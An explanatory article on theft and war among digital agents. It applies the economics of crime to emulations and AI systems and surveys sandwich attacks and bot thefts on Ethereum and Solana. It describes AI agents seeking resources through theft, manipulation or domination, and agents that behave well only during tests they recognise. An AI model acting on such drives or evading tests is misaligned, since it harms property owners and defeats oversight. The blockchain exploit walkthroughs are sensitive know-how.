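# Theft and war over resources among digital agents when property rights are imperfectly enforced

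## Digital agents, what they own and who protects it

A digital agent is software that pursues goals and can hold or use resources. It needs computing hardware, electricity and usually money to pay for both, and other agents may want the same resources. Human societies manage such rivalry with police, courts, locks and habit. It is uncertain whether anything comparable would protect what digital agents hold, and in some of the futures that researchers have described, it is unclear whether any existing institution could. These researchers ask when agents would gain by stealing from one another, when disputes would end in war, and how much would be lost in either case.

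The simplest digital agents follow fixed rules, like a program that trades from an account its owner has funded. AI systems choose their own steps towards a goal. A language-model agent, for example, operates other software by generating text. An emulation, which nobody has built yet, is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an economist's essay that calls emulations "uploads", explains how engineers might build one without understanding how a brain thinks. They would learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a cell or synapse, changes state in response to its neighbours, record every unit and connection in one person's brain, and run the resulting model on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it.

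Questions about theft arise even when a digital agent doesn't legally own the resources it holds. The money in a trading program's account legally belongs to the person or company running the program, but the program can spend that money as long as it controls the account, and loses it if another program gains control.

Digital agents, unlike human owners, can be copied. Hanson describes reading out the state of an emulated brain and writing it into new hardware while the original keeps running, which gives two minds that are identical at first and then diverge. Saved copies also serve as backups after an accident. In his economic example, an emulated contract lawyer agrees to be copied whenever the copy could repay a loan for its hardware and still earn enough to find life worth living. Unless someone stopped them, a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract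 law fell close to the lowest that any one of them would accept. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the same process ending with wages that just cover expenses such as rented hardware and bandwidth. An agent earning that wage has almost nothing to spare, so a modest theft could leave it unable to pay for the computer it runs on.

### Resources that thieves take and resources that thieves copy

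Economists call a good rival when one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else. For example, a processor that is busy with one agent's work cannot do another's at the same time. The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists four basic resources, which are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). All four are rival, but they differ in what a victim can recover after a theft. A thief can return a stolen server, but not the processor hours and electricity already used.

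Money is a rival good even when it exists only as digital records, because the ledger lets each holder spend a given unit only once. But a thief can copy the password or cryptographic key that authorises a payment and leave the original in place. The owner loses the money only when the thief uses the copy to spend it first.

A thief can copy code, model weights (the numbers, set in training, that store a model's learned abilities) or a trained mind and leave the victim still holding the original. The victim loses exclusive control, and with it the power to charge for use. Shulman considers a firm that pays for expensive experiments to produce a more skilled emulation. If others copy the result freely, competition between the copies drives wages down to subsistence and the firm recovers little of what it spent. He expects the temptation to pirate emulations to be stronger than for any software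 today, because emulated labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any program does now. He thinks patents and copyright could help, but with great ethical and practical difficulties.

An emulation is a person stored as a file, so stealing one causes worse harm than lost revenue. Hanson warns that pirates who stole a single copy could duplicate it millions of times and, in secret, use torture to force the duplicates into slave labour. He therefore expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security. They may prefer physical bodies with "skulls" that self-destruct if someone breaks in, and they may hesitate to travel as a stream of bits without strong cryptography.

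The difference also affects what anyone can do after a theft. A victim may never notice that a copy exists, and an order to return the file achieves little if the thief can keep a duplicate. But a stolen mind does nothing until it runs, which takes hardware and power. Theft of copyable things therefore tends to increase competition for rival ones, because each new copy is another claimant on the same stock of machines. Anyone who can inspect the machines also has some chance of finding the copies, though hidden or distant hardware would be hard to inspect.

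### Property, theft and war

An agent has a property right over a resource when others normally respect, or are made to respect, its claim to control that resource. Enforcement is whatever prevents, reverses or punishes the taking of property. An authority, the owner or other agents can supply it. Hanson's self-destructing skull is an example of enforcement by the owner. Omohundro credits Shulman with another, in which an agent changes its own goals so that it values retaliating against anyone who harms it, even at a loss to itself, and then reveals the change to potential attackers. The threat deters them if they believe it.

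Enforcement is rarely complete. The insecure share measures how far it falls short, as the fraction of what agents produce that others could take by force or fraud. It ranges from zero, when enforcement is perfect, to one, when there is none.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each rent 100 servers in a data centre whose operator keeps a register of who rents which machine. Together they produce 1,000 units of output a day. They hold 800 units where no one else can reach them, and a capable intruder could take the other 200. The insecure share is 200/1,000, or 0.2. It would still be 0.2 even if nobody stole anything for a year, because it measures how much output could be stolen rather than how often theft happens.

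Now A obtains the passwords to five of B's servers and runs its own work on them overnight. This is theft, which means taking particular holdings while leaving the wider system of property in place. The register still lists the five machines under B's name, and the operator can lock A out. A does not want the register abolished, because it also protects the 100 servers that A rents.

Suppose instead that A and B both stop accepting the register. Each cuts the other's power and network lines, seizes whatever machines it can reach and keeps only those it can defend, and the operator cannot stop either of them. This is war, meaning organised fighting over who controls resources, in which the system of property between the parties has broken down. The difference between theft and war is whether that system still holds, whatever the scale. Taking 50 servers is still theft if the register continues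 to settle who owns what, and a fight over five machines is war if neither side recognises any rule about them. Theft can also lead to war, because B has less and less reason to honour A's entries in the register if A steals often enough and the operator never acts.

Some authors have wondered whether agents that share values would need property at all. The main example is Shulman's superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values might reduce stealing between copies of one emulation, but copies of other emulations might still rob or enslave them. They would need enforceable property rights against those outsiders, and once such a system existed, extending it to dealings among themselves would take little extra effort. The reply seems right at least that even a perfectly harmonious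 group would need protection from outsiders.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire

This matters mainly if digital agents would have a use for one another's holdings. The best-known argument that they would is Omohundro's, which he set out in the essay behind *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) and has restated several times since.

The argument starts from an agent that scores each possible outcome with a utility function and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Almost any outcome worth scoring takes computation or physical action, and both use up the basic resources. If V(R) is the highest expected score an agent can reach with resources R, then V never falls as R grows, because the agent can always leave a surplus unused, and for most goals V rises. Acquiring resources is therefore a useful intermediate aim even for agents whose final aims have nothing in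 common. Omohundro calls such aims "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would play better with more computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would therefore both serve its goal, and nothing in that goal counts against either. An agent also benefits from acquiring a resource early, because it can use the resource for longer and keep it from rivals.

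Omohundro expects an agent to seek resources that others own by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Its choice depends on how strong it judges the owner to be. It has reason to trade with an owner who can defend a resource or punish anyone who takes it. It may manipulate or steal from an owner who is careless or easily deceived, and if its advantage is large enough, it can take control of everything the owner has. A fight between agents of similar strength would waste resources on both sides, so each has a motive to keep the peace and to adopt measures that make it last. One such measure is energy encryption, Omohundro's proposal for storing energy in a form that is useless to anyone without the owner's key.

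Indifference to what others want, even without malice, is enough to give an agent an incentive to exploit them. The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI blog formalizing convergent instrumental goals* relates this argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will converge on the same intermediate ones. The same post presents a mathematical model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who argue that rational agents tend to seize resources under very general assumptions.

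Mark Waser disputed this conclusion in 2008, arguing that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so highly capable systems would be less of a threat than Omohundro supposes. Thompson (2025) instead assumes a greedy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and finds that it still holds back from taking everything under fairly weak conditions, for instance when its victims can flee to a rival or when it profits from their future output.

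Thompson's result points to the main gap in the chess-robot story. Because V rises with R, an agent has some reason to want more, but that reason may be weak, and stealing may be worse than buying once the agent accounts for the risk of failure and punishment. The argument also concerns agents that maximise a score that ignores other owners' losses. Designers can try to add those losses to the score, though Omohundro doubts that piecemeal prohibitions would be enough. A robot that feels revulsion within ten feet of a cash machine can rob people from just outside that distance, and if it may not use force itself, it can hire someone who will. He wants both cooperative goals and a system of law and enforcement, much as human societies rely on both conscience and police.

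### The futures in which the question arose

Hanson and Shulman both approached the problem by studying economies of emulations. Hanson examined how an economy of copied workers would function, with piracy as one of its hazards. He thinks that property rights, contracts and trade, which have long governed people living near subsistence, could govern emulations too. Shulman was more doubtful about legal enforcement and also considered conflict between states. He suggests that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks, so a country with a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly outweigh the rest in economic and military power. With a large enough lead, it could disarm them.

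Bostrom warned, in Shulman's summary, that unrestrained evolutionary competition among emulations could eliminate happiness, conscious experience and humour from the future, because minds that devoted no resources to them would outcompete minds that did. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean any world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and cites the rise of agriculture as a past change that nobody chose. One remedy in this literature is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could in principle enforce property rights everywhere.

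Omohundro wrote about AI systems that redesign themselves. These systems need not derive from human minds or have any human scruples, so his version of the problem is the most extreme.

In all of these futures, imperfect enforcement leaves agents worse off even when no one steals. If B assigns ten of its 100 servers to watching for intruders, it gives up a tenth of its capacity to protection whether or not A ever tries to break in. Agents also put resources into armaments so that they can take from others or threaten them, which prompts the other side to do the same. Fighting destroys agents, machines and stored energy, though backups make casualties harder to count, since an emulation with a recent saved copy may lose only a day's memories. Agents also lose the benefits of collaboration. A and B never begin loans, trades and joint projects that would have profited them both, because neither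 can trust the other with its property.

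## When stealing pays

An agent that would benefit from someone else's servers will not necessarily steal them. Economists usually analyse the choice with a model from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than that of any other use of the same time and resources. The model is easy to apply to software because it doesn't assume that thieves have special motives. They differ from honest people only in what they stand to gain and lose.

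### The thief's calculation

Suppose agent A is considering a theft from agent B, and A cares only about its average profit. The loot is worth g. Trying costs c, which includes whatever A could have earned honestly in the same time. With probability p someone catches A, and A then gives up the loot and pays a penalty F. Theft pays when

(1 − p)g > pF + c

which is the same as saying that p is below (g − c)/(g + F). If the loot is worth 100 units, the attempt costs 5 and the penalty is 200, the threshold is 95/300, so theft stops paying once the chance of capture passes about 32 per cent. Now suppose A owns only 20 units, so that nobody can make it pay more than 20. The threshold becomes 95/120, and the chance of capture has to pass about 79 per cent before A is better off leaving B alone.

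Becker's own formula differs slightly, because his thief, if caught, is penalized but keeps the loot. Forfeiture is the better assumption for a stolen server, which the owner can take back. Becker's version is often more accurate for a stolen file, since the thief may have a copy that nobody finds. The table shows the chance of capture above which theft is no longer profitable in each case, again with loot of 100 and a cost of 5.

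| Penalty the thief can actually pay | Thief forfeits the loot | Thief keeps the loot |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 32% | 48% |
| 20 | 79% | theft always pays |

In the bottom right-hand case the thief makes 75 units even if capture is certain.

Penalties also have to grow with the size of the theft. George Stigler points out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take 5,000. An agent that owns only 20 units is always in that position, because it can't be fined more than it has. If the loot rises from 100 to 10,000 and the penalty stays at 20, the chance of capture has to exceed 99.7 per cent to deter the theft.

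Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes across American states, which found fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier. The likelihood of conviction usually mattered more. These are correlations among human offenders. A program built to maximise an expected score might follow the formula more closely than people do, but it would still have to estimate p, and if it underestimated its chance of capture, it would attempt thefts that lose money.

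### Why some theft remains

Even a competent enforcer will not prevent all theft. Stigler observes that enough police could identify almost every speeding car, but that no society pays for that many. Becker makes the same point by minimising the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Eliminating offences would make the last two costs too large.

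An individual owner faces a smaller version of the problem. In the model of *Individual precautions to prevent theft* (1991), a potential victim minimises the expected amount stolen plus the cost of precautions. Suppose intruders take 40 units a day from a data centre that has no monitoring, and each monitoring program uses 5 units a day. One program cuts the thefts to 15, two cut them to 6 and three cut them to 3. Counting both theft and monitoring, the owner loses 40 units a day with no programs, 20 with one, 16 with two and 18 with three. Two programs are best, and the owner accepts losing 6 units a day to theft because a third program would use 5 and save only 3.

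Too much enforcement can also weaken deterrence. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because honesty no longer keeps people safe. In the earlier example, if an honest agent has a 5 per cent chance of receiving a 200-unit penalty by mistake, it loses 10 units on average. The chance of catching a real thief then has to rise from 32 to 35 per cent to deter theft as well as before. Such mistakes seem likely among copies that look and behave alike.

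### What theft wastes

When A takes 100 units from B, the total stays the same, but whatever the two spend on the theft or on preventing it is wasted. If A spends 5 units on breaking in and B spends 10 on monitoring, those 15 units produce nothing, whoever ends up with the 100. Economists long treated such transfers as harmless to society as a whole, but Gordon Tullock disagreed in a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft. He argued, as he recalls in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003), that theft leads both the prospective thief and the prospective victim to invest resources. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extended the reasoning to war.

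The resources wasted on theft can approach the value of what is stolen. Becker argues that if anyone can take up thieving, people will do so until the value of their time, equipment and risk roughly equals what they steal. Digital agents could reach that point quickly, since a profitable thief can be copied as fast as hardware becomes available. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, adds that there are further losses when a thief damages something during the theft or values the goods less than their owner did. A thief that wipes a trained model from a server to use the processor may destroy far more than it gains.

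B may still have good reason to guard its servers. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, argues that a lock is wasteful only if the same resources could feasibly be put to better use. Given the thieves who exist, a lock protects property and makes it more productive. Locks are wasteful compared with a world with fewer thieves, but B cannot bring that world about by going without them.

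Anderson (2021) estimated that crime costs the United States $4.71–5.76 trillion a year, or $2.86–3.92 trillion after subtracting transfers from victims to criminals. More than half of the cost therefore remains without the transfers, although the estimate covers violence and fear as well as theft. How much digital agents might spend on guards and arms would have to be estimated separately.

### Punishing an agent that has copies

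A penalty deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent values. Prison and execution are serious threats to people because each person has one body and one life. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An emulation deleted as punishment could then be restored, losing only a few minutes of memory and the price of new hardware, unless the enforcer also found the archive.

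Deletion might not be a punishment for members of a superorganism. Shulman describes members that agree to be deleted as a routine part of their work, so that a copy saved at peak performance can take over the next job. To deter them, an enforcer would have to threaten something the whole group values, such as its hardware.

An agent can also protect its assets by having a copy commit the theft. A could copy itself, give the copy 20 units and send it to rob B. If the theft succeeds, the copy passes the loot to A. If it fails, B can take the copy's 20 units but not A's savings. Human criminals use accomplices in a similar way, but accomplices want a share and may testify. A copy that has A's goals might want nothing for itself, and it could delete itself afterwards so that it can't testify. The arrangement is riskier for A if the copy cares mainly about its own future, because it may then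 keep the loot, or confess in exchange for being allowed to keep running.

One answer is to make the original, or the whole family of copies, liable for what any copy does. Hanson expects liability to fall on the "clan", meaning all the copies of one original human. If A's clan has 200 units to lose, the threshold in the example returns from 79 to 32 per cent, and the other members have a reason to monitor A. Clan liability requires the enforcer to know which clan the thief came from.

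Enforcement is more expensive where nobody can impose a heavy penalty. Catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker shows that if offenders respond only to the product of p and F, society saves money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. In the table, raising the penalty from 200 to 2,000 allows the chance of capture to fall from 32 per cent to under 5. Nobody can impose such a penalty on an agent with a hidden backup and 20 units, so deterrence has to come from catching it more often.

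### Hidden culprits and cheap attempts

For p to be high, an enforcer has to notice the theft, trace it to the right agent and seize something that agent owns. Suppose a data centre's operator notices 80 per cent of intrusions, traces half of those correctly, and can reach the assets of half the agents it identifies. Then p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, even though each stage succeeds at least half the time. With a penalty of 200, the thief still makes an average profit of 35 units.

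Software can also attempt theft far more often than a burglar can. Suppose each attempt costs 0.05 units and one in 1,000 succeeds, taking 100 units. A thousand attempts then cost 50 units and make an average profit of 50. Theft is therefore profitable even against a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, which the victim may consider excellent.

Repeated attempts raise the risk of capture. Stigler gives the chance of at least one capture in n attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of capture on each attempt. If p is 0.1 per cent, 1,000 attempts carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one capture. If the thief keeps its loot but a single capture exposes it to a penalty of 200 units, the expected penalty is about 126 units, and the campaign loses money. Stigler concludes that human criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts, each for a large sum.

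That incentive disappears if nobody can link the attempts to one another. If each attempt comes from a new account holding 5 units, a thousand attempts lead to one capture on average, and the thief loses 5 units but still makes a profit of 45. So whether mass theft is profitable can depend almost entirely on how hard it is to create a new identity. But enforcers learn an offender's habits from each capture, as Stigler notes, and with software they can apply what they learn everywhere at once, because a single patch may close the same hole on every server.

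Weak enforcement could also increase the share of agents that steal. Shulman argues that when emulations compete for hardware at subsistence wages, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the rest. He is writing about honest productivity, but stolen income can buy hardware too. Suppose an honest lineage earns exactly what its hardware costs, while a thieving one earns 5 per cent more than that each week and spends the surplus on new copies. The thieves would double in number in a little over 14 weeks, while the honest lineage would not grow. As the thieves bid up the price of hardware, honest agents may be unable to pay for the machines they run on. A population with very few thieves could therefore end up with many, even if no honest agent started stealing.

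### Stolen minds

The profit from stealing a mind depends on how much more its work earns than its hardware costs. Hanson expects competition to bring almost all emulation wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He concludes that wages this low would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. A thief would likewise gain little by stealing an ordinary worker when it could hire one for not much more than the running costs. Hanson also expects some emulations to let anyone copy and run them, so no one would need to steal those.

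Shulman worries about theft of unusually productive emulations. A developer might train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest. Whoever steals the latest template gets the benefit of every round with one break-in. Shulman suggests that a superorganism could protect such an investment without help from the law, because its members would refrain from copying themselves to excess. That deals with disloyalty inside the group, but an outsider could still steal a member's file. A loyal member might, however, refuse to work for the thief.

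A mind may also be worth stealing for what it knows. Hanson lists exposed secrets among the reasons most emulations would fear mind theft. An emulation that remembers a password could give a thief access to everything the password protects. The thief could question the emulation repeatedly, restarting it each time from the same saved state so that it remembers nothing of the earlier attempts.

Mind theft also falls in the table's worst column, where the thief keeps the loot. Deterring it would take a heavy penalty, a high chance of capture or both. Enforcers might be willing to pay for that. Hanson predicts that mind theft would provoke great moral outrage, and Stigler expects societies to spend more on preventing graver offences.

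### Logs, inspections and bonds

Several features of software work against thieves. Computers can record what runs on them in far more detail than anyone can record a person's day. Hanson thinks law would become easier in some ways among emulations, because archived copies could show what a suspect knew and intended, and operating systems and tiny physical identity tags could protect property better than present methods do. A short-lived copy of a police officer could search private records, report only the violations it found and then end, so that nothing else it had seen would be revealed.

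Inspection is more informative when agents are copies. Shulman describes putting copies of an emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the software itself, which no employer can do with a human applicant. The results apply to every other copy made from the same saved state, at least until experience changes that copy.

Staged situations can deter theft even when nobody is watching. Hanson expects emulations to agree to enter occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality. An emulation that finds an unguarded account would then have to consider that the account might be a test, and he thinks such suspicions would make emulations especially loyal in unusual situations. In the formula, p would be highest for the thefts that look easiest. This works only if the tests are convincing, because an agent that learned to recognise them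 would behave well only during tests.

A bond can deter a thief who has little to lose. Before A may rent servers, it deposits 180 units with a third party, which pays them out if someone proves that A stole. A now has 200 units at stake instead of 20, and the threshold falls from 79 per cent to 32 per cent. An agent on a subsistence wage cannot spare 180 units, but its clan or an insurer could post the bond, and would then have good reason to inspect the agent first.

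These safeguards work only if someone can keep the logs out of the thief's reach and refuse service to agents that will not accept inspection or post a bond. Hanson himself says the strong surveillance needed to regulate copying would be hard to manage. He also expects his emulations to be less inclined to crime because they are humanlike and mostly old in subjective years, but this may not hold for AI systems of other designs. On public blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, anyone can open a new account without posting a bond, and automated theft is already routine.

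## Theft between trading programs on public blockchains

Many computers keep identical copies of a public blockchain's ledger, so no single operator can change a balance or cancel a payment. Ethereum, a blockchain that researchers have studied closely, also runs smart contracts, which are small programs that hold and move money according to their code. Trading bots on Ethereum control funds, act within seconds and regularly take money from people and other bots. Courts have seldom been involved. Every completed trade leaves a permanent public record, so researchers can measure what the bots take more exactly than anyone can count burglaries.

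### How a sandwich trade works

A trade on Ethereum takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, the next batch of entries in the ledger. Until then, the network's computers pass it to one another and it waits in a public queue called the mempool. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explains that any program can read this queue and simulate what a waiting trade will do. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order of the trades in it, and bots can pay for a good position.

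The order of trades matters because many blockchain exchanges are automated market makers, smart contracts that hold reserves of two currencies and trade with anyone. Each purchase of a token raises its price for the next buyer, and each sale lowers it. A bot that sees a large purchase waiting can buy the token first, let the victim's purchase push the price up further, and then sell. This is called a sandwich trade because the bot's two trades enclose the victim's.

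*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025. A trader had sent an order to spend 0.83 ether, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO. A bot bought first, spending 1.586925 ether on 319.5 million RATO, which raised the price. The trader's order then bought 157.4 million RATO, 5.8 per cent fewer than the 167.1 million it would have bought without the bot. The bot immediately sold all its RATO for 1.641604 ether, gaining about 0.055 ether, or nearly $130 before fees. The three trades were the tenth, eleventh and twelfth in the same block, so nobody else could trade between them.

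An order usually includes a slippage tolerance, which sets the worst price the trader will accept. If a bot pushes the price past that limit, the order fails, so the tolerance caps how much a sandwich attack can take.

### Bidding for first place

Daian and colleagues mostly measured a simpler kind of bot, which finds two orders at inconsistent prices, then buys from one and sells to the other in a single transaction. On 15 November 2018 somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Two bots detected the offer and began to outbid each other to have their transactions processed first. The auction was over after about five seconds, with a winning bid more than five times the opening one, but bidding continued and reached 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winner took about $267 and paid about $5 in fees, while the loser paid about $1.50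 for its failed attempt.

Daian and colleagues estimated that such bots had taken in more than $6 million in revenue by 2019, a lower bound because the estimate covered only some exchanges. The winning bot kept a median of 65 per cent of each opportunity after fees, and most opportunities drew no rival. People who had lost money left messages on the public page of one leading bot. One claimed to be a single parent in a job they hated and asked for mercy. Nobody could verify these stories, and such appeals could work only on the bot's owner.

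The profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions now goes by the name of maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### Theft or fair play

In regulated markets, a broker who trades ahead of a client's order often breaks the law, while a firm that reacts faster than others to public news does not. A sandwich trade resembles both, because the bot reads only public information, but that information is another trader's order, which the trader had to reveal in order to trade.

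The ledger prevents bots from moving a trader's coins without authorisation, but it does not protect the trader's place in the queue or the price at the time the order was sent. Defenders of sandwiching can point out that the order stated the worst acceptable price and that the trader got at least that. Those who call it theft can answer that the trader accepted a margin for ordinary price movements, while the bot moved the price on purpose. The economics of theft applies on either view, because the bot gains at the trader's expense and both spend money, the bot to capture that gain and the trader to prevent it.

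### What the bots take

The tracking service EigenPhi recorded an average of more than 4,400 sandwich trades a day on Ethereum between October 2022 and September 2024. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test and found 1.79 million attacks on orders in Ethereum's public queue over the three years to June 2026. A typical attack earned about $10. The attacks came from 195 bots, one of which carried out 55 per cent of them.

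Bots made much more by sandwiching orders that some mechanism was supposed to protect. They earned more than $346 million after fees over the same three years, nearly all of it on Solana, a rival blockchain.

Victims lose more than the bots keep. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) estimates that attacks on privately sent Ethereum orders in November and December 2024 cost victims about $409,000 and made attackers about $294,000. Half of the individual losses were below $27. Heimbach and colleagues find substantially fewer attacks on private orders, partly because gaps in the data had made some public orders look private, so both totals are probably too high.

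Counts also depend on what qualifies as an attack. A program that trades constantly will sometimes enclose another trade by accident, so Heimbach and colleagues counted a bot only if it had made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60 per cent of them were profitable before fees, and sandwiches made up at least a quarter of its trading. In *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that most sandwich-like patterns on rollups, cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, were not genuine attacks and that the median profit from these patterns was close to zero.

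### Bots that rob bots

A sandwich bot reacts predictably to bait, which makes it a good target. In June 2026 somebody took about $7.5 million from the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth. According to Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot*, the attacker created fake tokens and let the bot make small but real profits by trading them over 97 blocks. During these trades, the bot's contract gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend the bot's real money. The trades did not use up the permissions and the bot never withdrew them, so the attacker could later empty the bot's accounts in one transaction.

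The bot's operator sent the attacker a message that began "Well played". The operator asked for about half the money back within 48 hours and threatened legal action. People who said the bot had robbed them also wrote to the attacker to ask for a share.

An earlier trap produced a criminal case. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They ran a validator, one of the computers that take turns to propose Ethereum's next block. A validator normally has to sign a binding promise to publish a block before it can see the contents, and a go-between called a relay keeps them hidden until then. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe what the brothers did:

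1. They placed eight bait orders when their own validator was about to propose a block, and the bots prepared sandwiches around them.
2. Their validator signed a promise in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the bots' trades.
3. The network rejected the block because it was invalid, which left the brothers free to publish another.
4. They built a second block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the same tokens. The bots paid inflated prices and ended up with tokens that were almost worthless.

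The network expelled the validator and fined it about one ether. By Becker's condition, a penalty that small could not deter anyone from taking $25 million, so any deterrence had to come from the courts.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering in May 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*, a prosecutor told the jury that "you can't tell a lie and deceive people to get their money", on Ethereum or anywhere else. The defence replied that the brothers had outsmarted other traders in a risky, unregulated market. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors asked for a second trial, but Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026.

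Fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person who receives it, and Clarke found none. No trader who posts an order agrees to a sandwich, she reasoned, so the bait promised the bots nothing. The false fields had no effect on the relay because it never checked them. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some crime that prosecutors had not charged. Her reasoning suggests that American fraud law will do little for anyone, bot or human, who loses money on Ethereum to a trick that involves no lie.

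### Paying for protection

Traders have responded by hiding their orders. On Ethereum, they can send an order through a private channel straight to the firms that assemble blocks. Heimbach and colleagues found that the share of exchange trades sent through the public queue fell from 60 per cent in mid-2023 to under 20 per cent in mid-2026.

Some private channels also auction the right to trade immediately after an order. The operator shows the order to other bots, which then bid. A large purchase often leaves the price out of line with other exchanges, and the bot that closes the gap makes a profit. The operator rejects bids that would harm the trader and gives the trader part of the auction proceeds. But the trader has to trust the operator, the block assemblers and sometimes the bidders not to misuse information about the order.

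Other blockchains protect orders differently. The table gives the findings of Heimbach and colleagues on protected orders from July 2023 to June 2026.

| Blockchain | Protection | Probable way round it | Sandwiches | Bots' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Private channels and auctions | Information from auctions | 30,607 | $255,000 |
| Solana | Only the next few block producers receive an order | Some block producers, later probably trading apps | 28.0 million | $345 million |
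| Tron | First come, first served | Faster connections | 38,567 | $643,000 |
| Base | One operator keeps the queue hidden | A software leak and predictable traders | 1,889 | $2,400 |
| Arbitrum | Similar to Base | None found | 0 | – |
| Monad (from November 2025) | Similar to Solana | None found | 0 | – |

On Ethereum, a bot can learn more about traders' orders by watching two auctions, MEVBlocker and MEV-Share, than by watching either alone. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and hides the slippage tolerance. MEV-Share publishes hints about each order and a scrambled version of its identifier. If the bot scrambles the identifiers in MEVBlocker's feed the same way, any that match MEV-Share's belong to real orders. A third auction, Blink, shows the whole order to approved bidders, so a trader is safe only if those bidders don't exploit it. About 63 per cent of the victims of private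 sandwich attempts appeared in the records of at least one auction. The auctions are therefore a plausible source of the leaks, but the orders could have leaked elsewhere.

Private orders can also become visible by accident, when Ethereum discards a block that its producer has already published. Some of these orders also reach the public queue. When they did, 87 bots competed for them, fees took 76 per cent of the gross profit and the median attack netted one cent. When the orders were visible only in the discarded block, far fewer bots noticed, fees took 11 per cent and the median attack netted $37. (These profits cover only the 46 per cent of attacks that the researchers could price.) This fits Becker's prediction that open entry would use up a thief's profit. But much of the money that bots bid for position goes to whoever assembles the block, so competition partly changes who gets the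 stolen money.

On Solana, attacks continued even after enforcers closed one route after another. Until March 2024 Jito, a company that supplies software to block producers, let bots watch incoming orders for up to a fifth of a second. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day before Jito ended this access. Investment pools and the foundation behind Solana then withdrew their backing from block producers that seemed to be helping the bots. The share of attacks in the blocks of suspiciously affected producers fell from 50 per cent to 2 per cent. But about 20,000 attacks a day still occurred, and 96 per cent of them now spanned more than one block. Users of Axiom, a trading app, made up more than 37 per cent of the victims. Nearly all of their orders carried a marker meant to prevent front-running, but the marker works only for orders that travel through Jito's system.

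Keeping orders secret does not help a trader whose next trade is easy to predict. On Base, three accounts bought a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times, spending a similar sum each time. A bot placed trades before and after theirs without needing to see an order, but it succeeded only about half the time and made about $200.

Encrypting orders until their place in the block is final would prevent many of these attacks. It would not stop a leak from the trader's own app before encryption, and it could delay the trades that bring prices back into line.

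### Limits of the comparison

People own these bots and decide what they do. When jaredfromsubway.eth lost its money, a human operator negotiated and threatened to call the police. There are also fewer independent parties than bots. All seven of the bots that specialised in private orders on Ethereum probably belong to one owner, and nine of the twelve on Tron received their first money from the same account. No two of those nine ever attacked in the same market, which could reflect either respect for territory among related programs or one owner dividing up the work.

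The ledger is also far better enforced than anything digital agents could count on in a world without authorities. Jaredfromsubway.eth's own contract had authorised the withdrawals, and the network rejected the brothers' invalid block. Everyone involved still accepts the ledger's record of who owns what, so these thefts do not amount to war. Daian and colleagues warned that block producers might one day rewrite the ledger's recent history to collect profits they had missed, which would be an attack on the ledger itself. They calculated that the bots' revenue in 2019 was already large enough to make this feasible. Heimbach and colleagues could not determine whether anyone had caused a block to be discarded to exploit the orders inside it.

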